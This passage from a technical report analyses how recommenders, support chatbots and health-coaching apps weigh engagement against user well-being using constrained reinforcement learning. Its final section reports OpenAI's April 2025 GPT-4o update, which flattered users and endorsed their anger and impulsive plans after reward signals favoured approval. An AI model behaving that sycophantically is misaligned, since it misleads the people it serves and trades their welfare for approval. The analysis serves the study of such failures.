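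Here $A_1$ is the extra watch time that an action brings compared with what the current policy would average from the same state, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two policies' probabilities differ. For given multipliers $\lambda_i$ with sum $\Lambda$, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=2}^{m} \pi_i(a \mid s)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{A_1(s,a)}{\Lambda}\Big).$$

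The product is a weighted geometric average of the specialised policies' probabilities. The exponential then shifts probability towards actions with more watch time. The formula has the same form as the one for RLHF with a drift penalty, except that the specialised policies replace the starting model.

Suppose a policy trained only on shares picks video A 80% of the time and video B 20%, and B brings one more unit of watch time than A. The main policy then picks A 77% of the time with a multiplier of 5, 60% with a multiplier of 1, and 35% with a multiplier of 0.5.

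Training no longer uses the minimum levels $C_i$. Staying close to a policy that earns many shares tends to protect shares, but training doesn't check their number against $C_i$ or raise a multiplier when they fall short. Cai and colleagues report no values for $C_i$. They gave every constraint the same multiplier because this was more practical for production, and they acknowledge that tuning each one would work better. The companion model with two limits had multipliers of 0.8 and 0.2, so there is no general reason to expect the multipliers to be equal. Although Kuaishou formulated a CMDP, the method it deployed is closer to a fixed weight on similarity to other policies.

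### Offline and live results

The offline test used public logs from 26,858 users of a video app, restricted to the 150 most-viewed videos. The researchers estimated how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to logged recommendations that the policy would have been more likely to make. The table shows changes relative to a model that imitates the logged recommendations. "Hate" is a button for rejecting a video.

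| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO, one value model | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| RCPO, separate value models | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Pareto method, which does not put watch time first | −7.4% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The last column is the most relevant to well-being. Users press the hate button on about one view in 2,000. Its use rose by 28% with a single value model but fell with separate value models. An assistant's most serious signals would also be rare.

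The size of the offline gains depends heavily on the scoring method. Under a second common measure, the two-stage method's gain in watch time shrank to 0.39% and its reduction in hate to 1.24%. Cai and colleagues also varied the shared multiplier from 0.00001 to 0.1. As expected, watch time fell as the multiplier rose, but interactions peaked at 0.0001 and then fell. If the original problem were solved exactly, raising the shared weight on interactions could not reduce their total. The researchers suggest that strong constraints interfered with learning.

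For the live test, the researchers randomly divided users among the methods, trained the models for a couple of days, and then measured results for a single day. They combined shares, downloads and comments into one auxiliary signal, so this test had only one multiplier. They compared the results with those of the platform's default ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
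|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (stage one) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method's fall in comments could be noise, because it is smaller than the 1% change in interactions that counts as statistically significant by the paper's rule of thumb (the threshold for watch time is 0.1%). Cai and colleagues attribute the fall to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting. Another possible cause is the combined signal, in which extra shares and downloads can make up for lost comments. An assistant with one limit on a combined well-being score would have the same weakness, since an increase in how supported users feel could hide a decline in their contact with friends.

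### Which channel should be the objective

The two-stage method does not require watch time to be the objective. Kuaishou could have maximised some measure of users' welfare, with a minimum level of watch time as a constraint.

In the two-state companion model, the two arrangements can lead to the same policy. Maximising satisfaction with the reliant share limited to 0.2 gives satisfaction of 0.8, and minimising reliance with satisfaction kept at 0.8 or more gives a reliant share of 0.2. They lead to different policies when the technology improves. Suppose developers find a better way to guide steady users, so that those who receive guidance become reliant with probability 0.02 instead of 0.05. If reliance is the constraint, this improvement raises satisfaction to 0.844 and leaves the reliant share at 0.2, but if satisfaction is the constraint, it lowers the reliant share to 0.09 and leaves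 satisfaction at 0.8.

When a constrained recommender improves, the gains go to its objective, while any measure with a binding limit stays at that limit. A company that maximises time spent subject to a floor on well-being would therefore tend to keep well-being at the floor unless someone raises it.

One reason to still treat well-being as a constraint is that training exploits errors in the objective's score, and well-being scores have large errors. A designer might therefore prefer to maximise something easier to measure, such as help with tasks, and tighten the well-being limits as the assistant improves.

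### Welfare measures in later recommenders

YouTube's system is closer to one with real limits. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how it keeps secondary metrics above minimum levels while the main model predicts long-term user satisfaction. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions. It uses the responses to estimate how different weights would affect each metric, then picks the smallest weights that meet every minimum. A metric that already meets its minimum gets a weight of zero. YouTube repeats this process regularly, for example daily.

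When the team deliberately changed the model in a way known to reduce one metric, the metric fell by 13.40% with a weight set by hand and by 2.25% with one set automatically. The 2.25% drop is larger than the 0.8% change caused by routine retraining. One metric in the test measured a property of the videos and the other measured the mix of formats, so neither limit directly protected users' welfare. The method also adjusts a ranking formula without modelling how users change, so it isn't a CMDP.

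Kuaishou has since added users' answers to a direct question to its training data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-click prompt that asks whether the user is satisfied with the current video. The prompt appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of prompts get a click, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The developers gave these answers their own set of parameters so that behavioural data would not dominate them, and combined the training goals with fixed weights. In a seven-day live test on two parts of the platform, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and time in the app rose by 0.40% and 0.34%.

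Li and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of sustained value to users. But the satisfaction question measures only how a user feels about one video. They also validated it by showing that satisfied answers correlate with higher engagement, which makes it poorly suited to finding people who enjoy each video but regret the evening they spent watching.

Other recent systems also treat engagement as evidence of satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) trains a model of users' inner satisfaction and reports a rise of about 7% in viewing time as its live evidence of success. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects biases in satisfaction labels and lists time in the app among its satisfaction metrics. *UniFormer* (2026), a newer Kuaishou ranking model, was judged on time, views and interactions. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a recommender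 that checks each suggestion against a welfare test before making it, but only in a simulated city with 250 residents.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A well-being feature added to a system that still maximises engagement can have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a randomised 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one.

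In a sample of 200,000 users, about 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use in the whole treated group rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. These users' responses to the reminders corrected this, and the app then recommended more videos in related categories such as games and anime. The experiment is strong evidence that use rose, but weaker evidence for this explanation, because it had no comparison group whose recommender stopped learning. The researchers also consider the possibility that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content.

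The campaign changed what the app showed without changing the objective it maximised. If late-night use had been a constrained channel, its multiplier would have risen as that use increased, whatever the cause.

### Breaks that preserve interest

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, study when an app should interrupt a user. Their model borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. A user's rate of use $x$ feeds on her interest $z$, and heavy use depletes that interest. If the app answers a share $p$ of her requests with a suggestion to take a break, then

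$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\alpha x + \beta z x(1-p), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z(1-z) - \delta z x(1-p).$$

The constants set how fast use fades by itself ($\alpha$), how strongly good content encourages it ($\beta$), how fast interest recovers ($\gamma$) and how fast use drains it ($\delta$). Setting both rates of change to zero gives the long-run levels

$$z^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta(1-p)}, \qquad x^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta(1-p)}\,(1 - z^*),$$

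and use is highest at $p^* = \max(1 - 2\alpha/\beta,\ 0)$. Users with $\alpha/\beta$ of at least a half need no breaks. The more strongly content draws someone in, the more breaks she should get.

When $\gamma = \delta$ and $\alpha/\beta = 0.25$, interest settles at 0.25 and use at 0.75 without breaks. The best policy answers half of all requests with a break, which raises interest to 0.5 and use to 1.0. But $x$ appears to count every request, including those that end in a break. If so, the rate of videos served falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the user opens the app more often but watches less.

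To apply the model, an operator tries a few break rates on small groups, predicts each user's response and fits that user's curve. In simulations based on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, this method raised long-term use by 5.98% over a policy without breaks. Suggesting a break whenever use passed a threshold did almost as well, at 5.74%, but only when the threshold was chosen in hindsight. The simulated users followed a discrete version of the same model, so the test shows only that the method can learn good break rates if people behave as the model assumes.

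Saig and Rosenfeld assume a close link between long-term engagement and well-being. In their model, deleting the app counts as a failure even when it would make the user better off, because her use falls to zero.

### Satisfaction that changes slowly

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) builds its model around a different hidden quantity, the user's satisfaction with the service. An app can recommend "Choc", which is appealing now but lowers satisfaction over time, or "Kale", which is less appealing but raises it. A running score of past exposure, $e$, shrinks by a constant factor at each step and then gains 1 for Kale or loses 1 for Choc. Satisfaction is $s = 1/(1+\exp(-\tau e))$, where $\tau$ sets how sensitive the user is to exposure.

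With the paper's settings, always recommending Choc drives satisfaction down to 0.08 and average engagement down to about 0.6. Always recommending Kale raises satisfaction to 0.92, but average engagement is only about 1.8 because Kale is dull. Mixing the two at random, with one third Choc, raises average engagement to about 2.7. The best policy recommends Kale when the user's satisfaction is low and Choc when it is high.

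But the app can't observe satisfaction and must infer it from noisy behaviour. Mladenov and colleagues found that with noisy estimates, the learned values of Choc and Kale became almost indistinguishable at most levels of satisfaction. They cite experiments in which changes to the quality and number of advertisements took months to alter users' clicking, and they estimate that the relevant horizon can reach 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

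It is hard to credit a slow outcome to one of an assistant's replies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better conversational style in all 300 turns in a month raises a well-being score by 0.3 standard deviations, and that every turn contributes equally. A standard experiment would need about 175 users per group to detect the effect of the whole month, and about 17,000 to detect the effect of changing 30 replies. Changing a single reply would have an effect of 0.001 standard deviations, which would take about 16 million users per group to detect.

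Mladenov and colleagues use the same idea in training. Their learner repeats each action for several steps so that small differences add up before it compares actions. In synthetic tests with noisy estimates, holding actions for three or five steps improved performance, nearly doubling it at best. The learner also reacts more slowly, which matters less when the hidden state changes slowly. A more flexible version applies a small penalty for switching actions. It gave smaller gains, and performance was worse with too large a penalty than with none.

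An assistant's developer could likewise compare styles by keeping each user on one style for several weeks. A fixed style would be dangerous if a user disclosed a crisis, so the per-turn limit on crisis replies would have to override the style.

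## Support and coaching systems with hand-set weights

Several research systems for emotional support and health coaching already weigh a user's immediate response against harms that build more slowly, such as dependence or the burden of too many messages. Their designers chose the weights by judgement or simulation instead of stating limits and solving for the multipliers. In the two-state companion model, a fixed weight did not hold reliance at a set level once users' responses changed. Judging hand-set weights therefore depends largely on what the designers measured afterwards.

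### A weighted score for each reply

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, aim for what they call "support without dependency". Their system writes several replies to each message and sends the one with the highest utility,

$$U = V_{\text{aut}} - Q_{\text{dep}} - 1.25\,Q_{\text{coer}} + 0.35\,V_{\text{sup}}.$$

The four terms are ratings, from 1 to 5, of a reply's support for autonomy, risk of encouraging dependency, coerciveness and supportiveness. Four small language models, the evaluators, supply the ratings. The dependency rating is a prediction from the text of one reply; nobody measures whether a user comes to rely on the system. With the weights that Manir and Oates set by hand, an extra point of supportiveness offsets only 0.35 points of dependency or 0.28 points of coerciveness.

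The system handles each message in four steps:

1. It reads the conversation along with a written description of the user, which covers her goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and current stress. It also retrieves stored facts, such as a dislike of pressure.
2. A small network turns this material into a "care signal" $m$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how vulnerable she is.
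3. A fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes five candidate replies. Four use preset levels of randomness. The fifth becomes less random as $m$ rises.
4. The evaluators rate all five, and the system sends the one with the highest utility.

In the paper's worked example, the least random candidate has ratings of 4 for autonomy, 3 for dependency, 2 for coercion and 4 for supportiveness, so its utility is −0.1. The care-conditioned candidate has ratings of 4, 1, 1 and 3 and a utility of 2.8, so it wins despite being less supportive. (The utilities printed in the paper don't follow its own formula, but they put the candidates in the same order.)

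The decision rule also limits risk on each turn. A reply is eligible only if $Q_{\text{risk}} \le \kappa(m)$, where $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is a learned estimate of risk and $\kappa$ varies with the user's estimated vulnerability. This limit could change which reply is chosen. Suppose one reply has ratings of 4, 3, 1 and 5, for a utility of 1.5, and another has 3, 2, 1 and 3, for a utility of 0.8, so the weights favour the first. If the limit applied to the dependency rating (3 for the first reply, 2 for the second) and were 2.5 for a very vulnerable user, she would get the second reply, while a less vulnerable user could still get the first.

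However, the paper gives no formula for $\kappa$, and neither of its two lists of inference steps includes the check. The published results therefore probably come from fixed weights alone.

Such a limit would also depend on a good estimate of vulnerability. On 400 test examples, the care signal correlated at 0.67 with labelled vulnerability. But the written description of the user includes a vulnerability score, which is 0.72 in the published example. Unless training removed that line, the network's input contained the answer. A real assistant would have to infer vulnerability from what the user writes.

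### Where the gain comes from

Manir and Oates generated 2,000 synthetic dialogues from templates, balanced across six categories such as repeated reassurance-seeking, overprotection and pressure through fear or guilt. They used 1,400 for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing. The main comparison covers 200 test dialogues. Its baseline is the language model fine-tuned on target replies. Another version was trained further by direct preference optimisation on pairs of replies ranked by utility.

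| System | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 3.791 | 2.327 | 2.053 | 3.615 | 0.162 |
| Care-conditioned reply alone | 3.760 | 2.396 | 2.224 | 3.615 | −0.150 |
| Preference training | 3.793 | 2.299 | 1.931 | 3.608 | 0.342 |
| Reranking (best of five) | 3.811 | 2.301 | 1.891 | 3.615 | 0.412 |

Reranking raises utility by 0.25 over the baseline. Based on the formula and the average ratings, the autonomy term contributes 0.020 of this gain, the dependency term 0.026 and the supportiveness term nothing. The coercion term contributes $1.25 \times 0.162 = 0.203$, about four-fifths of the gain.

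The next table shows how much the result depends on the chosen weights, using the same averages and changing one part of the formula at a time.

| Weights | Gain from preference training | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.180 | 0.249 |
| Coercion at 1.00 instead of 1.25 | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| Coercion at 0 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Dependency at 2.00 instead of 1.00 | 0.208 | 0.275 |
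| Dependency alone, at 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

The ranking of the systems is fairly robust. With the other weights unchanged, the weight on dependency would have to reach about 35 before preference training overtook reranking. The size of the gain depends much more on the weights, and very little of it comes from reduced dependency. The 0.026 fall in dependency is equivalent to a one-point improvement in one reply out of 38.

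This calculation re-scores replies that the published weights had already selected, without re-running the selection. With a higher weight on dependency, the system would sometimes have sent a different candidate, and preference training would have used different pairs. A designer who cares mainly about dependency might therefore get a larger reduction than the table suggests.

A more basic problem is that the same evaluators both select and grade the replies. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises the average score even when the replies are equally good. If the evaluators' errors had a standard deviation of 0.215 in utility and were independent across the five candidates, this effect alone would raise measured utility by 0.25. The preference-trained model has a related advantage, because its training pairs came from the same utility.

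The human check is too small to be conclusive, and Manir and Oates call its result directional. One annotator compared the baseline with the reranked system on 24 selected examples and preferred the reranked reply 14 times and the baseline 10 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the reranked system about 27% of the time.

The evidence for the care signal is also weak. The care-conditioned reply alone did worse than the baseline. Manir and Oates argue that it still supplies useful candidates, because reranking without it scored only 0.025. But that is below the baseline's 0.162, which is odd if the baseline's reply is among the candidates. The care-conditioned reply also won in only 34 of 200 cases. If removing it changed nothing else, those cases would have to lose an average of 2.3 points of utility to explain the low score. The comparison probably changed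 something else, such as the other sampled replies.

Manir and Oates also ran the baseline on ten real emotional-support conversations, where its utility fell to 0.037. Most of the fall must come from lower ratings for autonomy or supportiveness, because the dependency rating was 2.26, slightly lower than on the synthetic dialogues, and coercion rose by only 0.03. Manir and Oates instead attribute the fall to higher dependency and coercion. They left testing reranking on real conversations to future work.

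### Rewards based on mood and talking time

Other designers have put weights on signals that are easier to compute. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty on sycophancy for assistants that talk to young people:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - 0.1\,\max(0,\ \text{sim} - 0.3),$$

where sim measures how closely the emotional tone of the reply matches that of the user's message. The penalty starts only when the similarity exceeds 0.3. Since similarity cannot exceed 1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.07, and it would rarely change the choice between replies whose helpfulness differs by a whole point. Jiao and colleagues offer both numbers as a theoretical starting point and report no experiments.

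The score measures emotional tone, so a calm reply that accepts a frightened user's false belief could avoid the penalty. Safe RLHF's cost model had a similar weakness because it reacted to alarming words.

*VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a robot that leads people through positive-psychology exercises. After each answer, the robot chooses whether to summarise, ask a follow-up question or ask for another memory. Its reward gives equal weight to how positive the user's face looks relative to their usual expression and how long they speak. Seventeen employees of a technology company used the robot over four weeks, and their well-being scores improved significantly.

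Those scores came from a questionnaire that was not part of the reward, which makes them a better test than the reward. But the workplace study used only the adaptive version of the robot, so the improvement could have come from the exercises rather than the adaptation. The reward would also be risky for a companion that is always available, because it would rise if a user talked to the companion for longer each week.

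### A penalty for too many messages

The weight in the toothbrushing app Oralytics is more carefully documented. A connected toothbrush records how each user brushes, and twice a day the app decides whether to send an encouraging prompt. Frequent prompts may annoy users or teach them to ignore later ones. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain how they set a penalty for this delayed harm.

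In a full Markov decision process, the app should send a prompt in state $s$ only if its immediate benefit exceeds the future value it destroys:

$$r(s,1) - r(s,0) \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s, 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s, 1\big].$$

Here 1 means sending a prompt, 0 means not sending one, and $V^*(s')$ is the best total attainable from the next state. Each user would provide only 140 such decisions over 70 days, and brushing varies a lot between sessions, so Trella and colleagues expected to have too little data to learn the right-hand side. They chose a contextual bandit, a simpler learner that maximizes only the immediate reward and so treats the right-hand side as zero. They then accounted for the delayed harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

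The reward is $R = Q - C$. Brushing quality $Q$ is the number of seconds of brushing, minus the seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The penalty $C$ applies only when the app sends a prompt:

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}\big[\bar{B} > 111 \text{ and } \bar{A} > 0.5\big] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}\big[\bar{A} > 0.8\big].$$

$\bar{B}$ is the user's average brushing quality over the last 14 decisions, and $\bar{A}$ is the share of those decisions on which she received a prompt. Both give recent decisions more weight. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Domain experts chose the thresholds. They believed people who already brush well lose patience sooner, so the first part of the penalty starts at a lower rate of prompts.

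Trella and colleagues planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100, which is a very large penalty. If a good brusher has recently received prompts 60% of the time, prompting her again subtracts the equivalent of 100 seconds of brushing from the reward. Her average is already above 111 seconds and the maximum is 180, so a prompt could add fewer than 69 seconds on average. The weight therefore acts almost as a limit on how often the app contacts her. The limit is less exact in practice because the learner fits a linear model, which can only approximate a penalty that jumps at a threshold.

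### How simulation set the penalty

To choose the two weights, Trella and colleagues built simulated users from the records of 13 people in an earlier study. That study had sent no messages, so the researchers had to assume how strongly prompts would affect each person. They also assumed that a simulated user who received too many prompts would respond less to later ones. In three versions of the simulation, the user's responsiveness fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its previous level. After a week, it recovered if the app had cut back on prompts and otherwise fell further.

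They then tried a grid of values for $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, simulating 72 users in each trial and averaging over 100 trials. They compared total brushing quality for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. Using no penalty gave the worst result on both measures in every version. The best penalty was larger when overuse of prompts did more damage.

Part of this result follows from the set-up, because the simulated users lost interest under the same conditions, with the same thresholds, that triggered the penalty. The simulation can therefore help choose the size of a penalty if users behave as the experts believed, but it doesn't test that belief.

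The best value of $\xi_1$ also differed between the two measures. For users at the 25th percentile, it was zero, because they seldom brushed well enough to trigger that part of the penalty. The team planned to use 100 as a compromise between average and worse-off users and among the three versions, and to revisit it as more data arrived.

Trella and colleagues judged every penalty by brushing quality alone, so the burden of prompts counted only if it reduced later brushing. If a user found the prompts irritating but kept brushing, her irritation would not have affected the choice of penalty. A separate limit on burden would protect her, provided that someone asked her how burdensome she found the prompts.

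### What the Oralytics trial found

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the pilot that the team ran with ten people in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 of them, because an engineering fault had spoiled the data of the other seven. The reward again combined brushing quality with an approximation of the delayed effects of prompts.

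The researchers asked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. An estimate can rise by chance, so for each of 16 situations they re-ran the algorithm 500 times on simulated users for whom prompts made no difference in that situation. They compared these runs with the real one.

The algorithm learned that prompts help in the evening when a user has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It also learned that prompts do not help in the morning when a user has been brushing for about 100 seconds, has received prompts 45% of the time and opened the app the day before. For mornings after poor brushing and frequent prompts, the apparent learning was no greater than chance would produce.

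These findings concern the reward after the penalty is subtracted, so a prompt could count as ineffective either because it didn't improve brushing or because its expected penalty outweighed the improvement. The paper leaves the trial's main health analysis to later work, so it does not establish that the app improved brushing. The trial also did not compare penalties of different sizes.

No choice of weight could have corrected the app's poorly timed prompts, which were scheduled by the usual brushing times that users had reported before the trial. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,808 half-day periods in which a user both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the user had brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, the user brushed an average of 2.2 hours later.

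A late prompt adds to a user's burden but cannot improve the brushing session that just ended, so the learner would tend to underestimate how much a well-timed prompt helps. Gullapalli and colleagues now predict each user's brushing time from recent behaviour and are testing this in a randomised trial. For a conversational assistant, the equivalent fault might be a suggestion to call a friend that always arrives after midnight, in which case a low score for the suggestion would not mean that users dislike it.

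### Weights that depend on the person

Oralytics learned one policy from all users' data, although its penalty depended on each user's recent behaviour. In simulations based on the trial, this shared policy did slightly better than separate policies for each user, with an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds against 69.4. A designer can still vary the reward from one person to another, as Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* for a language-model coach that analyses data from wearable devices.

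Their coach can answer directly or use a tool to run code, search the web or send an email. Its reward for user $i$ is

$$R_i = \alpha_i\,R_{\text{user}} + \beta_i\,R_{\text{tool}} + \gamma_i\,R_{\text{eng}}.$$

$R_{\text{user}}$ comes from the user's star rating. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if a tool succeeds, −1 if it fails and 0 if the coach uses none. $R_{\text{eng}}$ is a small score for qualities such as speed and clarity. The weights depend on the user's health literacy, which a questionnaire measures before the first session.

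| User's health literacy | User's rating | Tool result | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose the coach draws a correct chart that the user rates one standard deviation below average, and the engagement score is zero. The reply scores −0.4 if the user has low health literacy and +0.2 if the user has high health literacy. The same dissatisfaction counts half as much for the second user, and the correct chart outweighs it. Ozolcer and Bae set these weights in advance. A designer could similarly put a higher weight or a stricter limit on dependence for isolated users, but someone would have to justify treating them differently.

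### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Ozolcer and Bae did not train a new coach. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from an old policy's logs, as in Kuaishou's offline test. The basic method gives each logged turn a weight,

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x_t)},$$

where $x_t$ describes the situation, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the old one. The estimate is the weighted average of the logged rewards, $\sum_t w_t r_t / \sum_t w_t$.

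For example, suppose the old coach used a tool in 25 of 100 similar turns, with an average reward of 0.6, and answered directly in the other 75, with an average reward of 0.2. A new policy would use a tool half the time. Each logged tool turn then has a weight of 2, and each direct answer has a weight of two-thirds. Each group has a total weight of 50, so the new policy's estimated average reward is 0.4.

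The method fails if the old coach never tried what the new one would do, or if the old coach's choices depended on something that affected the ratings but is missing from $x_t$, such as how hard the question was. For the star ratings, Ozolcer and Bae used a version that starts from a model's predicted ratings, corrects them using the weighted logs, and adjusts for the 20% of turns that users left unrated. The system had not recorded the old coach's probabilities, so they had to estimate them.

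The data came from seven students, who rated 280 of 350 turns. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, and a rule that accounted for health literacy scored 0.113. The intervals overlap widely.

This ranking depends on how the parts are combined. Always using a tool scored lower than never using one on the unweighted sum of tool results and engagement (0.229 against 0.328), and slightly lower on satisfaction. Ozolcer and Bae warn that the columns use different scales and estimators and do not add up to the total. Even so, a policy that leads on the total but trails on both separate measures is a weak candidate for release.

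They also divided users by health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope). The table shows the estimated change from never using a tool to always using one, with satisfaction measured in standard deviations.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
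| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Only one group gains on both measures, while users with low literacy and high self-efficacy lose heavily on both. An average across all users would hide this difference. But with seven students split into four groups, at least one group contains a single student, so a row may reflect one person's preferences. User identity also explained only 1.6% of the variance in the actual ratings. Ozolcer and Bae point out that people could still differ in how they respond to tools, but it would take a larger sample to show this.

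Person-dependent weights also require the system to identify the user's type. In a separate simulation, Ozolcer and Bae gave the coach a small bonus during the first two turns for learning this type. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the share of goals achieved rose from 93.5% to 97.0%. However, the coach reportedly identified the type with only about 5% accuracy, while random guessing among the four types would give 25%. If that figure means what it appears to mean, better identification does not explain the improvement.

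Off-policy evaluation could test a limit on dependence without exposing users to an untried policy, but its estimates would be unreliable over long periods. Ozolcer and Bae use it only to estimate the reward on single turns and make no claims about long-run effects. A whole conversation's weight is the product of the ratios for each turn, where each ratio is the new policy's probability of making the logged choice divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each logged choice, the weight is 64 after six turns, already above their cap of 50 on any weight, and about a billion after 30. An estimate of dependence over a month would therefore rest on a few conversations whose logged choices happened to match the new policy's throughout.

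## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for sycophancy

Hand-set weights can also fail in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained what had happened in two posts that week.

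### What OpenAI reported

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its model updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the resulting model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

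Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test against the existing model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it did not use any test of sycophancy in deciding whether to launch. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

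OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised optional trials before some launches and better notice of small updates. In its first post, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

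OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up signal is only a suspected cause. Still, changes that look harmless separately could fail together. Suppose the old reward scored a flattering reply 0.2 below an honest one, and each of three changes raised the flattering reply's relative score by 0.08. Any one change would leave the honest reply ahead by 0.12, but all three together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

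### The episode as a constrained problem

OpenAI has not described its process as a CMDP. Restated as one, the episode has user approval as the objective and sycophancy as a limited channel:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{approval}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{syc}}(\pi) \le d.$$

According to OpenAI's account, only the weight on another signal restrained sycophancy, and nothing raised that weight when the signal's influence fell. A primal-dual loop would have raised the multiplier when sycophancy exceeded the limit $d$. The same limit could also have been used as a release test to block any candidate above $d$, no matter how much users liked it.

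Such a test needn't be large. Suppose the old model endorses a bad premise on 10% of test prompts, the limit is 12%, and the candidate must pass HC-RLHF's upper-bound test at 95% confidence. A candidate that also scores 10% would need about 610 prompts to pass. With 300 prompts, the bound would be almost 13% and the candidate would fail. A candidate that scores 15% would fail with any number of prompts.

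The harder requirement was a measure of sycophancy that OpenAI trusted enough to act on despite good A/B results. A test built from factual errors might have missed a model that encouraged anger or rash decisions. The test would also have to include memory. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a short profile of a simulated user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A model could therefore pass a test without memory but exceed the sycophancy limit in ordinary use.

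The limit should also be a fixed number rather than a comparison with the previous version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the limit allowed each update to be two points more sycophantic than the last, the rate could rise by ten points while every update passed.

### When preference training raises sycophancy

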